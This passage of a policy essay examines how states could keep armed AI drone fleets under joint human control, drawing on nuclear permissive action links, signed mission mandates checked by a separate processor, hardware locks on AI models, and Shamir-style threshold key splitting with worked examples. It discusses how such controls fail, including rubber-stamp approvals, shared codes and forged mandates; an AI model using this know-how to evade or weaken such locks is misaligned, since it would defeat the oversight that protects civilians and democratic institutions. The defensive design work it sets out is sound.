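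A second officer with the same screen and the same skill will catch 80 per cent of the two remaining visible errors. That leaves an average of 10.4 wrong targets, and more officers could never bring the number below ten, because the other ten errors do not show on the screen. If the second officer instead uses a separate source that reveals 80 per cent of all the errors, only 2.4 will be left. The percentages are invented, but with any similar figures the state would gain far more by giving the second officer a separate source than by giving them the same screen.

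An outdated record may have contributed to a missile strike on a school in Iran, though this has not been publicly confirmed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. US military investigators said that American forces had probably carried out the strike. The building once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016, and by 2026 the school had its own website. House Democrats asked whether AI had helped select the target, and the Pentagon has still not released its findings. If the targeting file still showed a military building, two officers reading it would both have seen a valid target, but one officer searching for the school by name could have found the error.

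People may give up a view they have already formed when an AI disagrees with it. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers identify people in briefly displayed images as enemies or civilians and decide whether to kill them in a simulated drone strike. A robot then gave a random opinion, and the volunteers could change their answers. When the robot disagreed, they changed most of their answers, and accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The volunteers weren't trained officers and the strikes weren't real, so the size of the effect may differ in a military headquarters. But the volunteers had answered before they heard the robot, while an officer who sees the AI's recommendation first has no earlier answer to defend.

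Five witnesses discussed such problems in September 2026 at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a congressional hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the system, and that AI has cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that a small change in a statistical AI system's input can greatly change its output. It can also be hard to work out afterwards why the system recommended a target.

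A story told at the start of the hearing shows how a person's own observations can prevent a mistaken attack. In Kirkuk in 2004, two young men fired a machine gun from a car near an American patrol. The squad leader, Nick Ellison, made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A second approver in a distant headquarters, with only a report of machine-gun fire from a moving car, would have had little reason to refuse permission to shoot.

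In July 2026, three members of the House, from both parties, introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would require human oversight or approval of intentionally lethal strikes and would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The verification rule is the more useful of the two for a drafter, but its value will depend on what counts as a non-AI source. An analyst's report is not an independent check if the analyst took the target's location from the AI.

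The same requirement would help with mandates. If the committee and the court both rely on a threat assessment written by the commander's AI, a single false report can mislead them both and so secure two of the three signatures. At least one of the two bodies needs its own analysts and access to raw imagery or to people near the mission area, even though this costs money and exposes secrets to more people.

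### Signs of a formality

A second approval can become a formality that people give without thinking. The easiest sign of this to measure is how long each approval takes. A 2024 +972 Magazine article by Yuval Abraham, which the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission placed in its record, described Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told Abraham that they had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that its analysts examined targets independently.

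A reviewer may be able to notice in twenty seconds that a drone's camera is pointing at a bus, but needs longer to read a mandate with ten fields and compare it with the evidence. A state could time careful reviewers on sample mandates and investigate any approval that takes much less time. It should also look for approvals made in batches, such as six mandates signed within a minute at the end of a shift.

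Refusal rates are harder to interpret. A committee that approves all 360 mandates in a month, at 12 a day, may have stopped reading them, or the commander's staff may have learned what it will reject and stopped asking for it. The record should therefore include requests the staff withdrew, mandates a keyholder sent back for changes, and how often each keyholder refused when the others approved. If the court has never disagreed with the head of government in a year of separate decisions, its signature has probably added little.

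Test cases show more clearly whether keyholders check mandates before signing them. An inspector can mix false mandates in with the real ones, each with a fault that a careful reader should find, such as an area that includes the parliament. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using X-ray machines that show images of weapons that aren't in the bag. The drones would have to reject the test mandates even if all the keyholders signed them, and the inspector who writes them must not work for the commander.

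Twenty tests would be enough to identify a keyholder who approves requests without checking them. Even a keyholder who misses only half of all faults has about a one in a million chance of catching all 20. But a perfect score doesn't prove that a keyholder is excellent, because one who misses a tenth of the faults would still have a 12 per cent chance of getting it. Keyholders may also learn to recognise the tests, so the inspector has to keep changing the faults.

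All these signs depend on records that someone outside the chain of command can read. At the September hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace urged the Pentagon to collect data on whether AI-assisted systems had identified targets correctly. The Pentagon has recently lost some of its ability to collect such data. Its inspector general reported in May 2026, according to Military Times, that a platform for managing data on civilian harm had lost its funding and that the senior committee overseeing the work had stopped meeting. A joint-approval law could require the military to keep records of approval times, refusals and test results, and to give the legislature's auditors direct access to them.

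## Locking the weapon until a code arrives

A two-person rule works only while the people holding the weapon are willing to follow it. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, or PALs, locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Soldiers who guard or seize such a weapon still need the code, which someone else may hold. A similar lock could keep a drone's weapons from firing before the keyholders approve, though the lock itself doesn't require more than one person's approval.

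### US weapons on allied airfields

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. American law kept the weapons in American custody, but at some bases that custody was little more than a guard. Late that year, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, toured the bases with Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) describes how Agnew saw German fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs at one airfield. He asked the young American guarding them what he would do if the German pilots ran out and started to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

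Chet Holifield told a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), which he chaired, that the Americans had "just a token custody". He worried about espionage and sabotage, and about a colonels' revolt in a country with an unstable government.

The lock was adapted from a device for preventing accidents. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how engineers at Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, were fitting warheads with sensors that prevented arming until they detected the motion of a real launch or fall. A demolition charge that soldiers carry into place never undergoes that motion, so Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, invented a switch that sat inside the weapon and closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. Agnew had heard about the switch at a routine briefing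 in 1960, and after the tour he realised that it could also keep a bomb locked until the Americans chose to send the pulses.

On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM 160), which committed the government to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those that US forces held. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had estimated the cost of five options, and Kennedy chose the broadest, which even covered the bombs for carrier aircraft in European waters. Kennedy signed the order four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* presents it as a response to that crisis.

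Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest. It could stop one deranged person, meet legal and political requirements for US control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis or battle, or make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. He thought the available equipment would probably stop a lone individual and would deter troops from unauthorized use. Making seized weapons useless would take more research.

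### The always/never dilemma

American policymakers wanted nuclear weapons that would always work when properly ordered and would never detonate through accident, error or malice. Sandia National Laboratories named its documentary *Always/Never* after these two demands. They conflict because any lock that can block unauthorized use can also block authorized use if the code is late, lost or garbled.

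The Joint Chiefs of Staff raised this objection at once. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, told Holifield's committee in September 1962 that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon, but that American forces could be "disarmed in effect" by a device rushed into service. He expected communications to be tenuous in a nuclear war, and did not want American troops left with weapons that would not work because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. The worry was realistic, since Holifield's group had found a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. The committee also had doubts about locks on weapons aboard US ships, where it thought they might cause delay and saw no foreigners to guard against.

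Wiesner answered that the code could be held at any level of command. If necessary, the American officer guarding the weapons could hold it, and the weapons would be as ready as they had been without locks. This meets Lemnitzer's objection, but it gives up control over that officer. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, describes the same trade-off: if one headquarters keeps all the codes, its destruction could disable the whole stockpile, but the further down the chain of command the codes go, the more likely someone is to leak or misuse them.

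The services eventually accepted the locks, partly because the locks were useful to them. According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), generals could now place weapons near the front line without fearing that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Stevens reports that the services also insisted on calling the device a "permissive" action link instead of the engineers' original term, "prescribed" action link.

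Installation was slow even though the government gave the programme the highest national priority in March 1963 (United States National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). Bellovin notes that some weapons in Greece or Turkey were still unprotected in 1974, and that half of the locks were still mechanical combination locks in 1981. Wiesner had recommended building an electronic lock into every future weapon, so that the option would always exist. A state buying 6,000 drones should likewise require the lock in the purchase contract, because once the fleet is in service its commanders will have a reason to put off every refit.

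### What is public about how a PAL works

Stevens describes a PAL as a switch in the circuit that arms the warhead. The switch stays open, blocking the arming current, until the right code closes it. Safety devices against accidents are also open switches in this circuit, but Sandia has always kept them separate from PALs because the two should close at different times. A PAL should close as soon as possible after the authorities approve, so that the weapon is ready, while a safety switch should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target.

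*Nuclear Command and Control* describes the resulting US rule, which sets three conditions for a detonation. The president or a lawful successor must have authorized it, the weapon must have sensed the right surroundings, such as the weightlessness of a missile in flight, and the officer in command must have given an unmistakable signal of intent. For a drone, the mandate would provide the authorization, which is the only condition that involves the keyholders. The drone would check its surroundings using its position and clock, and its commander's order would signal intent.

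The codes have grown from four digits to six and then to 12. Modern PALs respond to several codes, which can unlock different groups of weapons, test the lock, relock it or change the code. Bellovin reports that the weapon permanently disables itself if someone enters too many wrong codes. This limit means that even a fairly short code gives real protection. If a lock allowed ten guesses, a thief would have one chance in 1,000 of hitting a four-digit code and one in 100 billion of hitting a 12-digit code.

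Designers also bury the lock deep in the weapon and surround it with a skin that resists tampering. Their stated aim is to make the weapon useless without the code, even to a thief who has the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory, but outsiders can't check whether they have succeeded. Some munitions are too small and simple to have a lock buried inside them, so the military keeps them in containers that detect tampering. Many drones would have the same problem. For the smallest, a locked and alarmed container that opens only with the keyholders' approval may be more practical than a lock in each machine.

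How the newest PALs block the arming path is secret. Bellovin, a computer scientist who has never held a security clearance, guesses that the lock may interrupt the high-voltage supply, or that the weapon's signals, software or detonator timing may be encrypted. He found no published evidence for encrypted timing, and he concluded that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work.

### Control passes to whoever has the code

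A PAL takes control away from the person holding the weapon and gives it to the person holding the code. The lock opens for anyone who enters the code, whether three institutions agreed to send it, one general already had it, or a clerk copied it from a safe. Any division of authority has to come from how people store and release the code, such as keeping its parts in separate safes or splitting it mathematically among several keyholders.

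In US practice, control can move quickly down the chain of command once a code goes out. Blair and colleagues distinguish a selective unlock code, which lets crews fire particular missiles at particular targets, from the universal code, which lets them fire all their missiles. A president who fears losing contact with the forces has reason to send the universal code early. Military commanders could then order further strikes that the president never approved.

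Taking the permission back is slow because the National Security Agency has to issue new codes, and couriers have to carry them and the associated equipment to each missile base and submarine. Recoding a missile base often takes a full day, and a submarine may need days or weeks just to return to port. An approval that expires automatically, as each mandate does, avoids most of this problem.

The Soviet Union divided control without the lock. Bellovin writes that when the United States offered it PAL technology in 1971, Soviet officials preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". The military, the KGB and a political officer all took part, which would have made a mutiny by officers harder. But all three answered to the Communist Party leadership, so they were separate authorities only in form.

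### Eight zeros

A code lock gives no protection if everyone knows the code. Blair (2015) maintained that until 1977 every Minuteman crew knew the code, which was eight zeros. He wrote that crews had to set a panel in the launch centre to these digits before they turned their keys. According to Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, Blair was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974. The Air Force denied his claim, stating in a document prepared for Congress that such a code "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile.

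Part of the argument is about what counts as a PAL. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused PALs with "use control systems". Elliott repeats the story of the zeros but points out that an eight-digit code matches none of the usual types of PAL, which fits Bellovin's objection. The United States Department of Defense had put off deciding whether Minuteman should have PALs, according to its *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

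This distinction does not reconcile the two sides, because the Air Force denied that anyone had used the zeros in any device to enable or launch a missile. Two months after his objection, Bellovin himself listed the launch code as 00000000 in a set of slides. The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Blair's account is more detailed, and he did the job himself, but most people who repeat it seem to rely on him, so they add little independent support.

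If Blair is right, the crews still had to follow the two-person rule and the launch procedure, but the code did nothing to stop them from launching without authorization. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports his claim that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, resisted the locks and misled successive presidents and defence secretaries about them.

An AI force could end up in the same position without anyone setting a code to zero. During a hard week of fighting, the three keyholders might sign a single mandate that covers the whole country, every class of target and the next 12 months. All the signatures would be genuine, and every drone would check them correctly. The law should therefore limit the area, force and duration of any mandate, and the drones should reject a mandate that exceeds those limits. Each month, an inspector from outside the chain of command should also send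 an unsigned order to a few randomly chosen drones, with their ammunition removed, to check that they refuse it.

American submarines went without such a lock for much longer than the weapons in Europe. Bellovin reports that the Navy's submarine-based missiles had a use control system by 1997, 35 years after NSAM 160. Blair and colleagues write that submarine warheads have PALs, which technicians unlock before mounting the warheads on the missile, while Elliott lists the type of PAL on these warheads as unknown. In either case, the PAL would not stop a crew at sea from using the warheads.

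The exemption had two reasons besides the Navy's wish for independence. Foreign troops can't easily seize a submarine, and sending a code to one is hard. The radio system that reaches submerged boats carries about one bit a minute, so a 12-digit code (about 40 bits) would take about 40 minutes to arrive. A digital signature of 512 bits, a common size, would take more than eight hours, so an AI-operated submarine would have to receive its mandate in port.

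### Where to put the lock in an AI force

Bellovin's general lesson is that the designer of a lock should find the one path that every use must take and block it. In a nuclear weapon, that path is the arming circuit. An AI force has no such path, because the acts that need joint approval include moving drones, massing them and changing their software, as well as firing.

| Place of the lock | What needs approval | What stays free |
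|---|---|---|
| Firing circuit | Any shot or detonation | Flying, filming, blocking a road, ramming |
| Signed mandate | Any mission, within set limits | The AI's choices inside those limits |
| Model weights | Loading the protected model | All that the model does once loaded, and the use of other models |
| Computing hardware | Running new or altered software | All that approved software does, and machines with ordinary chips |

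A lock on the firing circuit comes closest to a PAL, and it would work even if the AI malfunctioned. But it would not have been enough in Seoul, where the order was to drag lawmakers out of the building. Five hundred drones with locked guns could still surround a parliament, film everyone who approached and fly into anyone who tried to enter. A drone designed to attack by crashing into its target could still hit it at high speed if only the warhead were locked. Within the country, the lock should therefore also cover the motors, so that an armed drone cannot leave its base without a mandate.

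Unlike a plain code, the signed mandate distinguishes one mission from another, but software has to check it. If the check is part of the same program as the AI, anyone who can update that program can remove the check. A better design puts the check on a small separate processor between the AI and the firing circuit. The AI could send a firing request, but only the processor could close the circuit, after checking the request against the mandate.

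Bellovin noticed that nuclear safety engineers prefer self-contained parts of this kind because they can analyse one thoroughly without understanding the rest of the weapon. The same reasoning applies more strongly to AI, because a review team can read a few thousand lines of fixed code, but nobody can predict what a large model will do in every case by reading its billions of numbers.

The separate processor also improves on older PALs because it needs only the keyholders' public keys. These can be used to check signatures but not to make them, so an enemy who captures a drone learns nothing that would help to approve a mission. An older PAL, by contrast, has to recognise the code itself. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that engineers could not give every weapon the same code, because a technician changing a power supply might learn it.

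Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how an AI model behaves. A state could store them encrypted and let the keyholders control the decryption key, so that a thief who copied the stored file would get nothing usable. But a drone has to decrypt the weights to use them, and from then on the model will work on any mission. If someone copies the decrypted weights, changing the key won't make that copy unusable. Encryption therefore helps protect against theft and lets the keyholders approve the first deployment of a new model, but it is a poor way to approve missions.

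A lock in the computing hardware would cover other models too. Engineers can build a chip that runs only software with the required signatures, or that stops when a signed permit expires. If the chip requires signatures from all three keyholders, a commander can't load an altered model alone. The chip is therefore the natural place to enforce joint approval of software changes. However, it can't distinguish a lawful mission from an unlawful one if both use the same approved model.

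Someone also has to sign the chip's own basic software. A manufacturer that can do so alone could change which signatures the chip requires. That power would make it a keyholder not named in the law. The keyholders should take over the chip's signing keys when the state accepts delivery.

For the invented fleet, the separate processor should control missions and the chip should control changes of model. The weights should also be encrypted as a precaution against theft. A state that can afford only one of these should choose the processor, because it still limits where and when a drone can fire if the AI model is faulty or disloyal.

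### What daily use changes

A drone fleet at war would have to unlock its weapons far more often than a nuclear force, whose weapons can stay locked for decades. With 12 mandates of up to 250 drones each, the locks would have to open as many as 3,000 times a day. If a technician had to plug a code box into each drone for two minutes, as crews did with early PALs, the work would take up to 100 person-hours a day, so in practice the approvals would have to travel over a network.

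This changes the always/never dilemma. If a lock wrongly stays shut one time in 1,000, the fleet would lose the use of about three drones a day, which a commander would hardly notice among other breakdowns. But if the network that delivers approvals fails before the morning's launches, it could ground all 3,000 drones at once. Lemnitzer's objection therefore applies much more to the approval network than to the lock.

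Under Sandia's rule about timing, the drone should receive its mandate as early as possible, on the ground and over a cable, and its weapons should unlock as late as possible, when it enters the permitted area. If an attack then destroys the headquarters, drones already in the air can finish their missions, but no new missions can start. The drawback is that the keyholders approve the mission some hours before the first shot, so their evidence may be out of date by then.

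A network also increases the damage from a false approval. One forged or extorted message could unlock thousands of drones within seconds, much as the universal code would unlock every missile. Each mandate should list the serial numbers of the drones it covers, and no mandate should cover the whole fleet. Unlocking 3,000 drones would then take 12 forged mandates, although a thief who has stolen all three signing keys can make 12 almost as easily as one.

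A lock controls only the machines that contain it, and a government could build more drones without one by copying the AI model, which takes minutes, and buying airframes, motors and ordinary chips. Nuclear planners did not have this problem, because nobody can copy a warhead and the material for a new one is scarce and closely guarded. The law would also have to forbid the armed forces and the police to own armed drones without a lock, and auditors would have to compare purchases of parts with the number of drones on the register.

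AI models also change far more often than warheads do. If the fleet gets a new model every month, the keyholders will have to approve 12 a year, and someone could weaken the lock with each update, by accident or on purpose. The separate processor should therefore stay out of the ordinary update system. Its code should rarely need to change, and any change should require every keyholder's signature and a technician with a cable at each of the 6,000 drones. At 15 minutes a drone, the work would take 40 technicians about a week. This slowness is useful because a leader could not remove the lock from the whole fleet overnight or without many people knowing.

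## Splitting a key among several authorities

A lock opens for anyone who has the code, so a state that wants several authorities to control its drones has to divide the code or key among them. Cutting it into pieces makes it easier for each holder to guess the rest. If two officials each know six digits of a 12-digit code, either of them has only a million combinations to try, while a stranger has a trillion. In 1979 the cryptographers George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently published a better method, the threshold scheme. Any k of the n keyholders can recover the key together, but a group of fewer than k knows no more about it than a stranger does.

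### Hiding a number in a line

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that can be opened only when at least six of them are present. For every possible group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's algebraic method instead gives each person a single number, no longer than the secret.

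For a threshold of two, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each keyholder gets a different point on the line. Two points determine the line, while one point leaves its slope open. A threshold of three needs a curve that takes three points to determine. In general, a threshold of k needs a polynomial of degree k − 1.

Suppose the secret is 11 and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it. A dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line f(x) = 11 + 5x. The arithmetic is modulo 17, so whenever a result falls outside the range 0 to 16, the dealer adds or subtracts 17 until it is back inside. The first keyholder's share is f(1) = 16. The second gets f(2) = 21, which becomes 4, and the third gets f(3) = 26, which becomes 9.

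On any straight line, the height at 0 is twice the height at 1, minus the height at 2. The first two keyholders therefore calculate 2 × 16 − 4 = 28, then subtract 17 to get 11. The second and third use a similar formula, 3 × 4 − 2 × 9 = −6, then add 17 and also get 11.

The first keyholder, acting alone, knows only that the line has height 16 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 16, a secret of 1 would require a slope of 15, and so on, so each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Because the dealer picked the slope at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely, however much computing power the keyholder has.

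The dealer must allow a slope of zero, or the first keyholder could rule out 16 as the secret. The arithmetic must also be modular. With ordinary whole numbers, the second keyholder's share would be 21, which is the secret plus twice the slope, so that keyholder could tell that the secret is odd. A real scheme needs a far larger modulus, since anyone can guess one of 17 numbers. For a 256-bit key, the modulus would be a prime with about 78 digits.

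### Requiring both branches

Under a plain threshold scheme, any keyholders can act together if there are enough of them. If the head of government, the committee and the court each held one share in a two-of-three scheme, the committee and the court could send out the drones against the head of government's wishes. The textbook *Cryptography* repeats a 1992 Time magazine report that using Russia's nuclear weapons required two of three parties: the president, the defence minister and the defence ministry. If the report was right, the minister and the ministry could have acted without the president.

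The dealer can require one institution's consent by splitting the secret into numbers that add up to it. Suppose an act needs the consent of both the executive and the legislature. The dealer gives the executive a random number, 6, which leaves 5 for the legislature. The dealer then divides the 5 among three committee members with another line, g(x) = 5 + 3x, so their shares are 8, 11 and 14. Any two members can recover the 5. The first two, for example, calculate 2 × 8 − 11 = 5, and adding the executive's 6 gives the secret, 11.

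One member's share happens to equal the secret, but that member can't know this. If all three members conspire, they learn that the legislature's part is 5, but the executive's part could still be any of 17 numbers, so more votes from the committee can't replace the executive's consent.

In *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (1990), Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, imagined a treaty-controlled act that needed the consent of two members of a Russian team and two members of an American one. If each team had three members, requiring any four of the six would not work, because three Russians and one American would be enough. The dealer can instead split the key into two national parts that add up to it, then divide each part among that country's team so that any two members can recover it.

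An approval policy lists every combination of keyholders that can authorize an act. In the example with both branches, the policy has three minimal entries: the executive with the first and second committee members, with the first and third, or with the second and third. Simmons pointed out in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* that plain thresholds are policies with unusually short descriptions. Cryptographers can enforce any list as long as adding a willing keyholder to a sufficient group never makes it insufficient, though a complicated list may require some people to hold several shares.

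The drafter should list which groups of people can authorize a weapon before anyone chooses a scheme for splitting the key, because the scheme will enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives an example in which, after the assassination of a British prime minister, any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals could arm a weapon. Three generals could therefore act without a civilian. Some governments might accept this for nuclear retaliation after an attack has killed most of the cabinet, but the same policy for armed drones at home would let three officers carry out a coup.

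Weighted shares can also let one person act alone, though less visibly. Shamir suggested that a company could give its president three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one. If signing a cheque took three shares, the president could sign alone. A law that requires three shares must therefore also limit how many one person may hold, or it may not require joint approval.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

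The company in Shamir's example signs its cheques with a device that reads the executives' magnetic cards and rebuilds the signing key from their shares. The device destroys the key after signing, so a thief who opens it between uses finds no secret. But it holds the whole key while it is signing, and someone who has altered it to keep a copy can sign every later cheque without the executives. If an AI force used such a device to sign mandates, whoever had altered it could forge new ones after the authorities had approved just one.

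Threshold signatures remove this weakness. Each keyholder's device uses its share to calculate part of a signature, and the parts combine into a complete one, so no machine ever holds the whole key. FROST, a well-documented method that the Internet Research Task Force published as RFC 9591 in 2024, produces Schnorr signatures. These suit threshold signing because the step that uses the key involves only multiplication and addition.

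The earlier shares can illustrate a simplified version. The signer multiplies the key by a number derived from the mandate, say 3, and adds a random number to conceal the result. The first two keyholders know that the key equals twice the first share (16) minus the second (4), but neither calculates the key. The first picks the random number 7 and calculates 7 + 3 × 2 × 16 = 103, which becomes 1. The second picks 9 and calculates 9 − 3 × 4 = −3, which becomes 14. The two parts add up to 15. A machine with the whole key, 11, and the combined random number, 16, would calculate 16 + 3 × 11 = 49, which also becomes 15.

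Each keyholder reveals only the 1 or the 14, and nobody can calculate a share from these without knowing the random number. A device must never use the same random number for two mandates, because an eavesdropper could compare the two results and calculate the share. FROST adds an earlier round of messages, in which the signers commit to their random numbers, and further steps that prevent a dishonest signer from combining several sessions to forge a signature.

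The drone checks a FROST signature against a single public key, as it would an ordinary signature. This is convenient, but the signature doesn't show which keyholders made it. An auditor who wants to know which two committee members approved a mandate needs a separate record.

The best arrangement for the invented fleet is probably to require a separate signature from each of the three institutions, with a threshold scheme inside each one. The mandate itself would then prove that all three had consented. Threshold signatures would let the committee sign without trusting any one clerk or machine with its key.

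A false share can also make the result wrong without any sign of the error. If the second keyholder in the earlier example submits 5 instead of 4, the calculation gives 10 instead of 11. Simmons worried that such an error would be discovered only when a missile's warhead had reached its target without being enabled. He noted that confirming a rebuilt secret usually takes one share more than the threshold. Confirming a signature takes no extra share, because anyone can check it against the public key before sending it to the drones. FROST also lets the signers check each part of the signature and identify whoever sent a false one.

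The dealer is another weak point, because anyone who chooses the secret and the line knows the whole key. The keyholders can avoid needing a dealer if each picks a random line and privately gives every keyholder one point on it. Each keyholder adds up the points received, and the total is that keyholder's point on a combined line that nobody has seen. Practical versions include checks that expose anyone who hands out inconsistent points.

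The US standards agency, NIST, invites cryptographers to submit threshold schemes for public study. A state that expects to use its drones for decades should follow this work, because a large enough quantum computer could forge FROST signatures.

### When office-holders change

When committee members leave office, copies of their shares may leave with them. Shamir proposed replacing the shares by drawing a new line through the same secret. If the slope changes from 5 to 9, the three shares change from 16, 4 and 9 to 3, 12 and 4. The new shares still give the secret, 11, but combining the old first share with the new second share gives 2 × 16 − 12 = 20, which is 3 modulo 17. So a spy who steals one share before the change and another after it can't use them to recover the secret.

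The keyholders can renew their shares without rebuilding the secret. They add to their shares the points of a line that is zero at x = 0, which leaves the secret unchanged. With the line 4x, the first keyholder adds 4, the second 8 and the third 12. Every drone can keep the same public key, so a committee could renew its shares each month with little effort.

Renewal doesn't help if too many people leave at once. Two departing members who kept the old shares 16 and 4 can combine them to recover the key, 11. As Shamir observed, a departing executive's share is gone only if even the executive can no longer access it. Secure hardware that never displays the share makes copying harder, but a former member can't prove that no copy exists.

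An election may replace half a committee in a day. If the number of departing members reaches the threshold, the committee needs a new key, and all 6,000 drones must stop accepting the old one. The simplest way is to have the old key expire soon after the committee's term ends. The three institutions would sign a short certificate naming the next key, and each drone would load it on the ground. Any change of keyholders, including this one, should require every approval that the most serious act requires.

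Adding members is easier than removing them. A fourth keyholder in the original example would get f(4) = 31, which becomes 14 (the remainder after dividing by 17), and nobody else's share would change. But if a committee grows from three members to nine while its threshold stays at two, the number of pairs that can act rises from three to 36. The law should state the threshold as a proportion of the members, so that adding loyal members doesn't reduce the fraction of the committee that must agree.

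### How many should have to agree

Raising the threshold makes it less likely that keyholders will approve a bad request, but more likely that too few will be available to approve a good one. Suppose each keyholder, independently of the others, has a 5 per cent chance of approving a bad request and a 10 per cent chance of being absent when a good one arrives. For simplicity, assume that nobody is absent when a bad request arrives and nobody present refuses a good one. These figures are invented, but a state could estimate the first from how often keyholders approve an inspector's false mandates and the second from its approval records.

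Under a two-of-three rule, a bad request passes if exactly two keyholders approve it (probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95) or if all three do (probability 0.05³), for a total of about 0.73 per cent. The last column of the table adds a 2 per cent chance that a single deception fools all the keyholders.

| Approvals needed | Bad request approved | Good request blocked | Bad request approved, with shared deception |
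|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% | 6.9% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 19% | 2.2% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 27% | 2.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% | 2.1% |

Requiring every keyholder to agree protects the state better from bad requests but causes much more delay. At 12 mandates a day, a three-of-three rule would block about three a day on average. A two-of-three rule would block about one every three days, and a three-of-five rule about one every ten days. These last two rules would approve fewer bad requests and block fewer good ones than a single keyholder would, because they require several keyholders to agree, but not all of them.

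Shared deception removes most of the difference between the rules. Requiring approval from three of five keyholders instead of two of three cuts wrongful approvals from 2.7 to 2.1 per cent. Keeping the two-of-three rule and halving the chance of a shared deception, perhaps by giving one keyholder a separate source of intelligence, cuts them to 1.7 per cent.

*Nuclear Command and Control* warns against assuming that if one person misses a mistake one time in ten, five people will all miss it one time in 100,000. Its counterexample is the flight from Minot, in which a series of checks failed together. Keyholders' absences can also have a common cause. A single network failure or an attack on the capital could remove all five at once, leaving too few to meet any threshold.

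The invented law requires all three institutions to consent, as in the three-of-three row, but each institution can have its own internal threshold. Suppose the nine-member committee acts by a majority of five, the court by two of its three judges, and the head of government has a deputy who can sign only when the head of government can't be reached. With the same 10 per cent chance of absence for each person, the share of good requests blocked falls from 27 per cent to 3.9 per cent. The internal thresholds alone would lower it to 12.6 per cent, and the deputy accounts for the rest of the drop.

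The same calculation puts the chance that all three institutions approve a bad request at about one in 83 million, but that figure is not credible because it assumes that they err independently. If there is a 2 per cent chance of deceiving all three at once, the true figure is about 2 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the institutions are separate authorities.

Some acts should still require unanimous consent. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, which required all three senior officers on board to agree. One of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Under a two-of-three rule, the other two could have fired it without him.

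A rule that blocks 27 per cent of good requests would ruin a daily campaign but may be acceptable for a rare act. The law can therefore set different thresholds for different acts, with a separate key for each. Armed deployment at home could need approval from seven of the nine committee members, and a mission abroad could need five. The drone would accept only the domestic key for any mandate whose area lies inside the country.

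### Shares held in reserve

Even a good threshold fails if an attack kills the keyholders or cuts them off. Military planners call this decapitation. Sending out the codes at the first sign of danger would avoid this problem, but it would also weaken control just when a mistaken launch is most likely.

Simmons proposed a compromise, illustrated with a missile battery that has 12 officers. In quiet times, each officer holds a share that has no effect yet, so even all 12 together can't work out the launch code. If the danger grows, their commander sends them one more share, and from then on any two of them can launch. Most of the secret material can travel by courier in peacetime, so only one short message has to get through when communications are congested or failing.

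The commander must also be able to take the permission back. The officers may have kept the activating share, so the code the missile accepts has to change after every activation, whether or not anyone used the code. Simmons suggested that the code could change automatically each day, or that entering a recall order could move the missile to the next code in a stored list. The second method could also produce a confirmation code for the officers to send back, proving that they had carried out the recall.

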